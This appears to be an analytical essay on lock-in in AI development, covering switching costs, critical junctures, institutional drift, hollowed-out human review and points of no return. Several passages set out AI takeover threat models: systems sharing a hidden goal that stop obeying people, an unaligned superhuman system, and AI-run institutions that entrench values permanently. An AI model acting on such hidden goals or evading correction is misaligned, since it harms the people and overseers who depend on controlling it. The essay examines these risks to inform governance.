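A country has one constitution and usually one tax authority, so citizens can't switch to a competitor the way customers can when a company's product is bad. Voters also find it harder to tell which law caused which result than shoppers do to tell that a product is faulty. Politicians who face an election in two years gain little from a reform that costs money now and brings benefits in twenty years. People in power can rewrite the rules to stay there, and those who write constitutions often deliberately make them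 hard to change.

State pensions become more expensive to replace the longer they run. In many countries, today's workers pay for today's pensioners and expect the next generation to do the same for them. If a government wanted each worker to save for their own retirement instead, one generation would have to pay twice, once for its parents and once for itself. The amount promised to workers also grows each year.

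A government can coordinate a switch that individuals could not safely make alone. Sweden moved from driving on the left to driving on the right on the morning of 3 September 1967, although more than 80% of voters had opposed the change in a referendum twelve years earlier. Political lock-in therefore depends partly on whether institutions can still make and enforce a joint decision, and AI might weaken that ability if it reduces people's influence over the state.

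### What it would cost to switch AI models and chips

There seems to be little lock-in to particular AI models. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye 2026, for the research group Epoch AI) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for an average of 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

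At that rate, a company that spends $1 million a year on a model could get the same performance a year later for about $77,000. Switching would pay for itself within a year if it cost less than $923,000. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a smaller price drop, five- to tenfold a year, but even a fivefold drop would save $800,000.

This evidence is less informative about lock-in to suppliers, since OpenAI made both o3 and Luna. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models for a home computer trail the frontier by a year or less. A company therefore can't keep an advantage for long with a model of fixed ability, and has to compete in other ways, such as connecting its models to customers' software, which could create a new form of lock-in. A bank that has linked an AI system to its payments would need to test any replacement thoroughly,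 and the cost of testing doesn't fall 13-fold every year. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article similarly expects the full cost of finished work, including checks and human approval, to fall much more slowly than the cost of the model.

Software is the main obstacle to switching AI chips. Engineers have written much of the world's AI code for Nvidia's chips, and a company that moves to another kind has to adapt and test its code. Large buyers are switching anyway. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of two million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Companies also replace their chips every few years, which gives them regular chances to switch. Changing manufacturers is harder, because Nvidia and Google both depend on the Taiwanese manufacturer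 TSMC, and a competitor would need years to match it.

### Training methods and published weights

Developers train new models often and could try a different method each time, but switching would mean giving up tools, hardware and years of experience that suit the present one, as it would for a reactor builder changing designs. A safer method might need several years of work before it produced equally capable models, and a company in a race may not be able to wait. Automated research could make alternatives much easier to explore. It could also leave them further behind, if AI systems are best at improving the methods that people have written most about.

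Jedlička uses the term "foundational imprints" for early technical and governance choices that leave traces in later models. The Sydney persona reached later models through text published about it. A developer can delete a model but can't remove every copy of what people have published about it.

Lock-in can also protect a useful feature. Many current models work through problems in ordinary language, which lets developers read at least some of their reasoning. Companies would adopt a new method that hid this reasoning only if its advantages outweighed the expense and effort of switching, and a small gain in efficiency might not be enough.

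The choice between open and closed weights, the numbers a model learns in training, is easy to reverse in only one direction. A company that keeps its weights private this year can publish them next year. Once it has published them and people have made copies, it can't take them back, though it can keep its next model private. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) argues that open models threaten the leading companies less than they seem to, because the companies' own models are also getting cheaper. That may limit how many customers rely on open models, but it doesn't stop someone from using an old one for a cyberattack.

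### Habits of delegation and legal categories

There is little direct evidence so far on whether the habit of giving work to AI becomes locked in, but the keyboard story suggests that lost skills would be harder to replace than software. An office might replace one AI system with another in a week, but to go back to working without AI, it would need people who know how to do the work, and it may have stopped training them years earlier. The fall in junior hiring that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found would be an early sign of this, if AI is the cause. David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, compared the information channels and codes that an organisation relies on to durable equipment. Staff who have learned to send every question through an AI system would have to rebuild their old information channels as well as their skills.

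Competition between AI companies lowers prices and makes it easier for customers to switch models, but it may also make them more dependent on AI in general, because going back to human workers becomes relatively more expensive. If a person does a task for $10 and an AI system does it for $1, returning the task to a person would multiply its cost by 10. If the AI system's price then falls 13-fold in a year, to about 8 cents, returning the task would multiply its cost by 130.

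Laws can have a similar effect by giving people something to lose. British railways carried coal in small, outdated wagons until the middle of the twentieth century, and collieries and other private owners held many of them. Research that Puffert describes found that larger, modern wagons under the railways' control would have cut operating costs by about 56%. But rules from the previous century required the railways to carry the old wagons or compensate their owners. A railway would also have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone. They disappeared only after the government nationalised the railways and the mines. This may be the kind of avoidable error that Liebowitz and Margolis doubted, though that depends on what it would have cost to change the rules sooner.

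Legislators could create the same problem with AI by letting companies with no human directors own property and sign contracts. Repealing such a law in its first year might affect only a handful of firms. Twenty years later, pension funds might hold shares in these companies and hospitals might buy medicines from them, so the government would have to compensate investors and find new suppliers before repealing the law.

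## Short periods of open choice and slow institutional change

In political science, a *critical juncture* is a short period in which choices matter far more than usual and have lasting effects. The first year of a law on companies without human directors might be one. Some political scientists think their field pays too much attention to such periods, because a rule can also lose its effect over decades without any change to its wording.

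### When choices matter more than usual

Capoccia and Kelemen, in *The Study of Critical Junctures* (2007), define a critical juncture as a relatively short period with a "substantially heightened probability that agents' choices will affect the outcome of interest". The probability must be higher than it was before the period and will be after it. The period must be short relative to the legacy it leaves, so a decade could be a juncture for an outcome a century later, but not for one the following year.

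One of their examples is Germany in January 1933, as the historian Henry Turner described it. About a dozen people decided that month whether Hitler would become chancellor, and the regime that followed lasted twelve years. Turner thought these people could have set up a military government instead, since the army could keep order, many officers disliked Hitler, and the Nazis were losing votes.

Turner also thought that a return to full democracy was no longer possible by then. The dozen men in Berlin had real choices, but the events of the previous few years had determined what those choices were. In *Informative Regress*, Dan Slater and Erica Simmons (2010) use the term "critical antecedents" for earlier conditions that combine with the events of a juncture to shape its long-term result.

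Capoccia and Kelemen think that political scientists borrowed too much from economists, whose models leave out power. The economist Brian Arthur, for example, imagines an island where many small accidents settle which side of the road people drive on. But in Europe, Paris made keeping right official in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests spread the rule to much of the continent.

They also exclude tipping points. When stress builds slowly, the probability of collapse rises steadily and no short period makes choices unusually important, although someone might still prevent the collapse just before the threshold. By this definition, Kasirzadeh's accumulative path could have a trigger but no critical juncture.

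To compare junctures, Capoccia and Kelemen suggest a score with two parts. The *probability jump* measures how much more likely the outcome became and how close to certain it was afterwards. *Temporal leverage* compares the time from the end of the juncture to the outcome with the length of the juncture:

score = (*P*₁ − *P*₀) ÷ (1 − ln *P*₁) × ln(*T*₁ ÷ *T*₀)

*P*₀ is the lowest probability of the outcome just before or during the juncture, and *P*₁ is its probability afterwards. *T*₀ is how long the juncture lasts, and *T*₁ is the time from its end to the outcome. The logarithm of the time ratio stops ancient events from scoring highly just because they are old. The probabilities in the first two rows below are Capoccia and Kelemen's, and the other numbers are invented.

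| Case | *P*₀ | *P*₁ | Juncture lasts | Outcome follows after | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early decision | 10% | 60% | 1 month | 5 years | 1.36 |
| Last-minute decision | 90% | 95% | 1 hour | 10 hours | 0.11 |
| Old system nearly falls, then recovers | 40% | 95% | 3 months | 10 years | 1.93 |

The formula clarifies what people disagree about when they argue over which moment was decisive. Historians aren't expected to calculate real scores with it, since nobody knows the probabilities.

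The last row has the highest score even though nothing changed. If a government nearly fell but survived, the choices that saved it mattered as much as those that would have brought it down. Researchers who start from a big change and look backwards for its origin miss these cases. Capoccia's work on interwar Europe therefore included democracies that survived a crisis as well as those that collapsed.

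### What a juncture leaves behind

In a 2000 article, the sociologist James Mahoney distinguished two kinds of sequence that can follow a period of open choice. *Path dependency and contingency* (2012) quotes his definitions. In a *self-reinforcing* sequence, an institution forms and then keeps reproducing itself, as QWERTY did. In a *reactive* sequence, each event causes the next. Russia's retreat in 1909 led it to rearm, which frightened Germany, and no step repeated or strengthened the one before. An early AI treaty could start either kind of sequence. Countries might build inspectorates that depend on it, or it might provoke a rival to leave and start a secret programme.

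A self-reinforcing sequence can start very small. The Treaty of Rome, which took effect in 1958, included an article that let national courts ask the European Court of Justice how to interpret European law. A low-level German customs official had suggested the article, and the governments that signed the treaty did not foresee its effects. National judges sent the European court a steady flow of cases, partly because they saw it as an ally in disputes at home. The court used those cases to turn a set of treaties into something close to a constitution.

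Capoccia and Kelemen contrast this with two famous rulings of 1963 and 1964, in which the court held that individuals could rely on European law and that it overrode national law. Those rulings look more important than the article, but the court had a constant motive to expand its power and plenty of cases to do it with, so it could have made them a few years later. The article could more easily have been left out, and replacing it later would have been harder.

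### Change without a decisive moment

In *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (2010), Mahoney and Thelen criticize theories of critical junctures for treating change as the breakdown of one set of institutions and its replacement by another. Britain's House of Lords changed gradually. The early Labour Party wanted to abolish it, but governments instead cut its powers in 1911, added members appointed for life in 1958, and removed most hereditary members in 1999. No single reform turned this chamber of aristocrats into the defender of civil liberties it had become by 2006.

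Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen classified types of institutional change in 2005. In *displacement*, new rules replace old ones, sometimes slowly. For example, markets in China and Cuba drew people away from state-controlled arrangements that still existed. *Layering* adds new rules to old ones. School vouchers, for example, can leave neighbourhood schools in place but weaken them by drawing away pupils and money. In *conversion*, people put existing rules to a new use, as when new leaders turned the YMCA from a religious mission into a community organisation.

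*Institutional drift* happens when a rule stays the same but its effects change because circumstances do. As people in Japan moved to the cities, the governing Liberal Democratic Party avoided moving parliamentary seats there too, and gained from the resulting imbalance in voting power. For example, if two districts each have one seat and 100,000 voters, and 50,000 voters move from one to the other, a vote in the smaller district then counts three times as much as a vote in the larger one.

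### How Americans lost protection they still had on paper

*Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (Hacker, 2004) is the standard study of drift. Hacker found that many risks had moved from governments, employers and insurers to individual families, even though the main American welfare programmes had survived the attacks of the 1980s and 1990s. Most scholars at the time believed that welfare states had survived because politicians found popular programmes too dangerous to cut. Hacker agreed that the American programmes had survived, but he examined how well they still protected people.

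Health insurance was his clearest case. Most Americans got cover through an employer, usually from an insurer that pooled the risks of many firms. In 1974 Congress passed a law mainly about pensions. A clause that almost nobody noticed exempted employers from state regulation if they paid their workers' medical claims themselves. Large firms rushed to do this, and so stopped sharing the costs of sicker workers elsewhere. Small firms couldn't safely follow, and insurers had more reason to avoid customers likely to be expensive.

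The share of workers with insurance from their own employer fell from 66% in 1979 to 54% in 1998. Among the lowest-paid fifth, it fell from almost 42% to just over 26%. Congress expanded public cover for poor families and children, but this made up for only part of the loss. The drift was political as well as economic, because once employers had their exemption, they only had to block amendments to it, and blocking a law in Washington is much easier than passing one. In *Layering and Drift*, Farrell (2005) took Hacker's work as a warning to left-wingers who thought Social Security, the state pension, was safe because nobody could abolish it.

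Some of what Hacker describes is closer to conversion, because employers were using their freedom under the tax rules to offer less. Medical costs were also rising much faster than wages, and some firms would have cut coverage under any rules. His argument that politics mattered rests mostly on the attempts to repair the system, the largest of which was President Clinton's health plan. It failed in 1994 after employers, insurers and conservatives campaigned against it.

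Junctures and drift are therefore often part of the same history. The 1974 law set a rule, its effect grew for two decades, and by the time a president tried to change it, powerful groups depended on it. Galvin and Hacker (2020), in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, argue that this is typical. Drift creates losers who demand reform, but it also limits what reformers can do, because they have to work around the old policy and often notice the problem late. When Congress did pass a major health reform in 2010, it left employer-based insurance in place.

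The same could happen with AI. Suppose a serious accident in 2035 makes every government willing to restrict automation. Their options will depend on whether hospitals and ministries still have people who can do the work. Rapid progress may also create more junctures while making each one matter less. By Capoccia and Kelemen's formula, three months of decisions that shape the next ten years have a time ratio of 40, but if AI changes so fast that the new rules are useless after a year, the ratio is only 4.

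### Was autumn 2026 a critical juncture?

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic and left the industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he called the companies' safety work inadequate under the pressure they faced, though he did not call it fake. He said researchers who saw the dangers carried on because they expected a competitor to go faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not make this decision alone.

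The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and said the company did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026) reports that Coxon's post had 104 million views within a day. A view means only that the post appeared on someone's screen, but few statements about AI risk have spread so widely.

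By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when it needed to. On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

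None of this is enough to make the autumn a critical juncture, because an issue can get more attention without anyone gaining more freedom to choose. Whether it counts as one also depends on the decision in question, since the same period can be a critical juncture for one institution but not for another.

The evidence so far suggests that this is not a juncture for whether the leading companies will keep building more capable systems. A juncture requires the usual constraints to loosen, and the constraint here is competition. Coxon complained that competition still determined what everyone did. Hubinger agreed with him about the danger but stayed. Bengio's advice faces the same difficulty, because a company can replace one researcher who leaves, though it might struggle to replace a hundred who left together.

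The case for a short period of open choice is stronger in American policy. Three weeks after Coxon's post, President Trump signed a voluntary accord on AI with leading companies. This suggests that options were open that had not been in the spring. However, the timing doesn't prove that the resignations had anything to do with the accord, and companies can abandon voluntary commitments.

According to *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis*, it is hard to know exactly what researchers mean when they call an event a critical juncture for some outcome. So it helps to name the outcome first, for example whether American law in 2030 will require a licence to train the largest models. Three kinds of evidence would then support calling the autumn a juncture: records showing that officials or company boards seriously considered such a licence, or a pause, and narrowly decided for or against it; signs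 that the choice was still shaping the law years later; and signs that it had become harder to reverse in the meantime. Only the first kind could exist by now, and it would mostly be in private files.

An earlier surge gives some reason for doubt. In March 2023 thousands of people, including Bengio, signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. The letter received enormous attention, but no leading company paused. However, people in 2026 knew how the letter had turned out and could try something else.

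Participants are poor judges of such periods. The deputies of 1789 thought the attack on the Bastille was a disaster, and the governments that signed the Treaty of Rome did not see how important one of its articles would be. People overlook some of these periods because the lasting effects that make them critical haven't happened yet. They exaggerate the importance of others because a crisis feels decisive to those inside it, and because anyone asking for support has a reason to say that now is the time to act. If a very consequential decision was made in autumn 2026, it may have been a little-read clause in a technical standard.

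### When human review becomes a formality

Many rules about automated decisions require human approval. Suppose an official reviews 20 benefit decisions in an eight-hour day, with 24 minutes for each. If the number of decisions doubles every year and the office hires nobody, after five years the official still signs every file, as the law requires, but has 640 a day and 45 seconds for each.

Something like this has happened in American health insurance. Many states expect a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours, compared with 25,000 hours if they had spent five minutes on each claim. A program had compared each claim with a list of approved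 treatments for the diagnosis, and doctors signed the rejections in batches. Cigna replied that the system sped up payment and that the reviews happened after patients had received care.

The program was much simpler than modern AI, which makes the case more worrying, because reviewers have better reasons to trust better systems. But Cigna built the process on purpose, so it isn't purely a case of drift, and conversion may describe it better. Hacker expects drift where a policy leaves little room for reinterpretation, while Mahoney and Thelen expect it where there is a lot. All three agree that drift is likely where opponents can block updates to the rules, and companies that save money from quick approvals would have a reason to block them.

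Courts can sometimes reverse the process. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court considered Uber's claim that its staff, and not just its software, had decided to remove several drivers from the app. The judges found the human involvement little more than symbolic and treated the removals as automated decisions under European data protection law. But this required someone to sue, and the drivers knew they had lost their work, whereas a person whose loan application gets 45 seconds of attention may never find out how briefly it was reviewed.

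Drift also requires that the rule once worked. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what they require. Some reviews may therefore have been nominal from the first day. Distinguishing these from reviews that declined would take several years of records on how long reviewers take and how often they overrule the system. Even these records could mislead, because reviewers should overrule a system less often as it improves. Airports test their X-ray screeners more directly, by inserting images of weapons that aren't in the bags and counting how many the screeners catch. An office that inserted faulty AI decisions in the same way would know within weeks whether its reviewers were catching them.

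## When an outcome becomes fixed

In stories about AI catastrophe, the outcome often becomes fixed at the same time as control visibly changes hands and people suffer. These events can be years apart. For example, when an office's reviewers stop catching an AI system's mistakes, the office looks the same as it did the day before, and the harm comes later.

The point of no return depends on which outcome one means and whose actions count. The *Titanic* hit an iceberg at 11.40 pm on 14 April 1912 and sank at 2.20 the next morning. Nobody could have kept it afloat after the collision, though most passengers didn't know that for an hour or more. But the number of deaths was not yet fixed. The ship had lifeboats for about 1,180 of the roughly 2,200 people on board, and the crew launched many of them partly empty. The lookouts could do nothing more after 11.40, but a nearby ship might have saved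 hundreds of people if its radio operator had not gone to bed.

The three dates fall at different points in the failure stories from earlier sections. Few of the stories give a date, so the first column is a plausible reading of each one.

| Story | Outcome becomes fixed | Control visibly changes hands | People suffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad ending of *AI 2027* | Between the vote in October 2027 and 2030 | 2030 | 2030 |
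| Coup using AI | When enough soldiers' and officials' posts go to systems that obey the plotter | Day of the coup | From then on |
| Gradual disempowerment | When people can no longer withdraw AI from essential work | Perhaps never | Decades later, perhaps only through lost influence |
| Accumulated damage | When society can no longer recover its resilience before a trigger comes | Never, since nobody takes control | During the build-up, and far more after the trigger |

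### Too late before anyone takes over

In *The date of AI Takeover* (2020), Kokotajlo dates AI takeover to the day when people working to reduce the risk can no longer reduce it much. This might be years before AI systems hold any political power. He argues that people planning their careers should care most about the earlier date.

He gives three examples. In the first, a developer has an unreleased superhuman system it cannot align, and competitors will soon build their own. There is too little time to persuade them to stop, so the outcome is settled even if the conquest takes years. In the second, fairly weak AI systems have spread through the economy and are so profitable that nobody can win a political fight to slow them down. In the third, AI is good at little except persuasion, but it has made politics so tribal that no government will take the risk seriously.

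Kokotajlo's date depends on which group he is considering. A campaigner who can't get a meeting with any minister may have lost all influence while a president could still change the outcome. If the point of no return is when nobody can prevent a disaster any more, it comes later than his date. He also allows that people may lose influence gradually. If their chance of preventing a disaster were 80% now and halved every two years, it would fall to 5% after eight years without any single day being decisive.

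Kokotajlo evidently thinks it is not too late. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that in July he and five co-authors proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040.

### A constitution that enforces itself

Lock-in is broader than a point of no return, because good outcomes can also become locked in. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define a feature of the long-run future as locked in at a given time if it was notably uncertain before then and far fewer possibilities have a real chance afterwards. They use the probabilities that an extremely well-informed observer would assign, perhaps after watching millions of similar civilisations.

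In *The Precipice*, Ord defines lock-in as key aspects of a civilisation's future becoming almost impossible to change. Applying this definition requires specifying who would make the change. A dictator who could hold free elections tomorrow, but certainly never will, has locked in his rule by the first definition but arguably not by Ord's. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge as a drawback that their own definition treats a rash, permanent decision the same as the view a society settles on after centuries of thought. According to *What is lock-in*, Riedel had earlier defined the term by a single supreme authority with stable values. The newer definition doesn't require a ruler, so it also covers a world that competition has forced into one form.

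The main claim of *AGI and Lock-in* is that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, would let an institution pursue almost any set of values for millions of years. The claim assumes that a large majority of the world's economic and military power backs the institution.

The institution would first train an AI system to understand a constitution and pursue its enforcement. It would keep copies of the system on several continents and use error-correcting codes to prevent them from degrading. When a new kind of dispute arose, it would start a fresh copy of the original system, explain the facts and ask for a ruling. Other AI systems would run the police, the army and the power stations, so the institution would not depend on anyone who disagreed with it.

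The goals of a system that keeps learning might change. The institution could therefore reset its systems often and use copies that had learned less to supervise those that had learned more. For important decisions, several copies could review the evidence in different orders and then vote. If an argument kept changing the copies' conclusions, the institution could ban it. In the extreme case, it could stop all philosophical and technological progress.

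A dominant institution could afford to watch for rebels. By one estimate, renting enough computing power to match a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022, so watching one person constantly would have cost about $88,000 a year. Computing has historically become 6 to 300 times cheaper each decade. If that continued, the yearly cost per person would fall to between $290 and $14,600 after ten years. The institution probably wouldn't need to watch everyone.

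Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are more confident that an institution could store its values than that its AI systems would never drift from them. They assume that someone solves the alignment problem, at least for systems of about human ability. If nobody does, they expect misaligned AI systems to end up in charge. They claim only that such stability is feasible, and they accept that almost nobody may want an order that its own founders could not change.

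### More control and fewer surprises

The philosopher William MacAskill goes further in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) and argues that lasting effects of this kind are fairly likely to begin within our lifetimes. He is responding to the view that the effects of anything short of extinction eventually fade.

He thinks they washed out in the past partly because rulers died and could not choose what the next generation would believe. AGI-based institutions would remove that limit, and so would immortality. If Stalin had been able to copy his mind in the 1950s, every member of the Politburo and every police officer could have been a copy of him. People could also design their successors. A future dictator might need no secret police, because he could fill his country with beings who sincerely supported him. People might also learn to edit their own minds, so that a religious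 zealot could make his faith immune to any evidence.

Rulers also lost power to events they did not foresee. MacAskill expects fewer such events as society approaches technological maturity, the point at which it has invented nearly everything it ever will. If one group dominated the world, no outsider could disturb it. If defence were much easier than attack, even rival powers could each hold what they had indefinitely, possibly including whole star systems. The race for star systems might start early, because launching small spacecraft at nearly the speed of light to every one in the galaxy would probably take only minutes or hours of the Sun's energy output.

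MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future, or how widely the possibilities differ, will fall by about a third this century. Suppose, for simplicity, that the future will be either excellent or worthless and that each is now 50% likely. If by 2100 a well-informed observer would give one outcome a 79% chance and the other 21%, the variance has fallen by a third. The first draw from the Pólya urn reduces the variance of the final result by the same share.

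He thinks most of this reduction will come from things other than human extinction or AI systems taking power from people, partly because extinction may be less final than it looks. If people died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would more likely than not build a civilisation eventually. Even if none did, he puts the chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe at around 50%. Preventing extinction would then mostly affect who lives here, and he treats which human group dominates the world the same way.

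The estimate is a personal judgment, and much of it depends on AI developing very fast. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill put the chance that an intelligence explosion starts within ten years at over one in three. His argument also requires that people can tell which lasting effects would be good. He makes a reasonable case that a world dictatorship would be bad, because people who seize that much power are more likely than others to be cruel and would never have to face an opposing argument. Immortality is harder to judge, because people who lived for thousands of years might entrench their prejudices or outgrow them.

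### Lock-in escape velocity

A ruler would not need all these technologies at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government that is very likely to hold power for 10 years. It uses those years to make another 20 years in power very likely, then uses those 20 to secure another 40. He calls this *lock-in escape velocity*. The outcome could therefore become fixed well before anyone has the means to rule forever.

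Whether this works depends on how fast the risk of losing power falls. If it stays at 10% in every period, the regime almost certainly falls in the end, just as yearly crises with a constant risk of war almost certainly lead to one. If the chance starts at 10% and halves each period, the probability of surviving forever is

0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × … ≈ 0.81

More than half of the regime's total risk comes in the first period, so its opponents' best chance comes while it still looks temporary.

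In general, if the chances of losing power in each period are *p*₁, *p*₂, …, and none of them is 100%, a regime can last forever only if they add up to a finite number. This is because 1 − *p* is close to e^(−*p*) when *p* is small, so the chance of surviving every period is roughly e raised to minus the sum. In the halving case, the sum is 10% + 5% + 2.5% + … = 20%, and e^(−0.2) is about 0.82, close to the exact answer.

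A declining risk of collapse isn't always enough for a regime to last forever. If the risk in each period is 10% divided by the period's number (10%, 5%, 3.3% and so on), the sum of the risks grows without limit and the regime eventually falls.

| Periods | Survival if the risk stays at 10% | Survival if the risk is 10% ÷ period number | Survival if the risk halves each period |
|---|---|---|---|
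| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 35% | 74% | 81% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 59% | 81% |
| 1,000 | Almost 0 | 47% | 81% |
| Forever | 0 | 0 | 81% |

In the third column, though, the chance of survival takes about five billion periods to fall below 10%, so "eventually" can be a very long time. The length of the periods matters too. If each period is twice as long as the last, as in MacAskill's example, and the risk in each stays at 10%, a regime has a 17% chance of surviving 17 periods, which cover 1.3 million years. If every period instead lasted ten years, its chance of surviving even a thousand years would be 0.003%.

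### What could make the risk fall so fast?

Removing one threat to a regime is seldom enough to make it last, because other threats remain. In a post for Econlib (2005), the economist Bryan Caplan argued that succession decides how long totalitarian regimes last, because they must expose future leaders to the outside world or fall behind it, and what those leaders see weakens their faith in the system. An analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite, indicates that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power only about four years longer, much less than Caplan's argument would suggest. Most would presumably still lose power in other ways.

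A regime might remove several dangers in turn, for example by replacing its soldiers with obedient machines in the first decade, absorbing its rivals in the second and solving succession in the third. Its risk of collapse would fall at each step, then stay at the level set by the remaining dangers. Ord puts the existential risk from natural disasters at about 1 in 10,000 per century. At a constant risk of that size, a regime would last a million years on average.

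Backup copies could keep one kind of risk falling. Suppose a regime stores its constitution at several sites, and each has a 1% chance of being lost in a given century before anyone can repair it. With three sites, the chance of losing all of them is one in a million, and with four it is one in a hundred million. Adding a site every century would easily satisfy the condition.

But this assumes that the sites fail independently. Identical copies share any flaw in their design, so adding more copies doesn't protect against it. Testing can find some shared flaws, but nobody has shown that the risk from the rest would keep shrinking. So there is a much better case that an order could last for a very long time than that it could last forever, though the difference may not matter to anyone living under it.

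### Past orders and rot

Every earlier attempt at a permanent order failed. The pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the worship of Egypt's other gods and gave his monuments names such as "Sturdy are the Monuments of the Sun Disc Forever". After his death, the old religion returned and people demolished many of his monuments. The Nazis' "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years. Holden Karnofsky has argued that this could be the most important century in history, but in his Cold Takes post *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in*, he calls lock-in one of the weakest points of his case.

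MacAskill replies that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles in one slot. A long record of change doesn't show that change will continue if society could enter a state it can't leave. If each century brings a 1% chance that some order becomes permanent, the chance that one does so within 10,000 years is 63%. History also contains losses that nobody reversed. In the thirteenth century, Pope Innocent III's crusade killed about 200,000 Cathars, members of a Christian sect in southern France, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe.

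The economist Robin Hanson made the best-known criticisms in the Overcoming Bias post *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a response to MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. Hanson argues that immortality does not make values stable, because cities, companies and nations have no natural lifespan, yet their values change. He also argues that immortality does not let anyone take over the world, since it is easy to imagine a world of competing immortals. MacAskill's argument therefore requires a power with stable values to defeat everyone else. Hanson thinks Bostrom's very fast takeoff is the only scenario in the book that comes close to this, and he doubts it would happen.

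Hanson adds in Overcoming Bias' *Will World Government Rot?* that large systems rot. He points out that programmers eventually have to replace old software because their additions make its parts too dependent on one another. Legal codes, companies and empires seem to decay in the same way. He cites a 2023 study of premodern states by Marten Scheffer and three colleagues, who found that a state's risk of ending rose for about its first two centuries and then levelled off. Escape velocity requires that risk to fall over time.

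*AGI and Lock-in* responds to the point about rot by arguing that software decays largely because people keep changing it to suit new hardware and new customers. An institution that reset its systems and stopped technological progress would have much less of this decay. But it could safely stop progress only if it had no rivals, or if its defences made them harmless. The response therefore depends on whether any group could reach that position. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed makes a large lead more plausible than it was in 2022, though a doubling is far short of the takeoff that Hanson doubts. The argument in MacAskill's newer paper also depends less on conquest, because two countries could build AI systems to enforce a treaty between them.

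Hanson himself takes part of the danger seriously. He writes on Overcoming Bias that a world government would have no outside enemies, so it could more easily preserve itself even if it did harm. He used to think such a government would be too incompetent to last, but in his post *Beware Competent World Govt* he concedes that futarchy might make it competent enough. Under futarchy, a system he has long promoted, people choose goals and betting markets choose the policies to reach them. A competent world government that aimed to preserve itself could suppress every rival while its population comfortably dwindled to nothing.

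Hanson also warns that precautions against lock-in could cause it. MacAskill's book proposed a "long reflection", in which humanity would limit competition and spend perhaps centuries working out what it values. Hanson thinks that any central power strong enough to enforce this could make its own values permanent. MacAskill had acknowledged a version of this problem, which he calls the lock-in paradox, in which people may need to lock in some institutions to prevent worse lock-in later.

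### Competition can also settle the outcome

An outcome could become fixed even while competition continues. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi describes an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His example is farming. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, nearly everyone became a farmer. Kingdoms rose and fell throughout, but the world did not go back to hunting and gathering.

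Assadi lists three things that could stop such a process: a world government, strong cooperation between many powers, or a defensive advantage large enough to let communities ignore their rivals. If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three are missing, its probability is at least the chance of that happening. Someone who thinks each has a 50% chance of being absent, given that the ones before it are absent, should put the probability of an evolutionary future at 12.5% or more. World government and defensive advantage are also on MacAskill's list of things that could make values permanent, so the conditions that would let people choose their future could also let a small group choose it for everyone.

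### One point of no return, two endings

Suppose that by 2031 AI systems run a country's electricity, payments, food distribution and military supply lines. The government could still go back to human staff, but doing so would cause a deep recession. By 2034 the former staff have retired, and switching the systems off would leave cities without food within days. No government would do that, and foreign rivals would not wait while the country trained replacements.

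Either kind of failure could follow. If the systems share a hidden goal, they might stop obeying one night in 2036, and any survivors would probably date the disaster to that night. If they have no such goal, companies and ministries might go on handing them decisions until, by 2060, elections no longer change anything important. Someone in 2035 could not tell which was coming. In both cases, the last good chance to prevent the failure may have been between 2031 and 2034, when the country could still manage without the systems.

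The point of no return could come at different times in the two stories. Systems without hidden goals might help retrain human staff, which would keep dependence on AI reversible for longer. A takeover could also begin in a world that hardly uses AI, as in Kokotajlo's example of the unreleased system, and its point of no return would have nothing to do with dependence. The persuasion he describes could come before either ending, because people who can't agree on what is happening will struggle to stop a dangerous project or a slow transfer of control.

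## What each account asks of alignment research and governance

In 2031, the country in the last example could still run its power grid and food supply without AI, and its government would have to decide what to do before it lost that ability. It would search its AI systems for hidden goals to guard against a takeover. It would also keep enough people in practice to run the grid themselves, even if the systems were obedient, to guard against a slow loss of influence. Little would happen if either precaution succeeded, but little would happen at first if it failed either, so the government would need some other way to tell whether each one was working.

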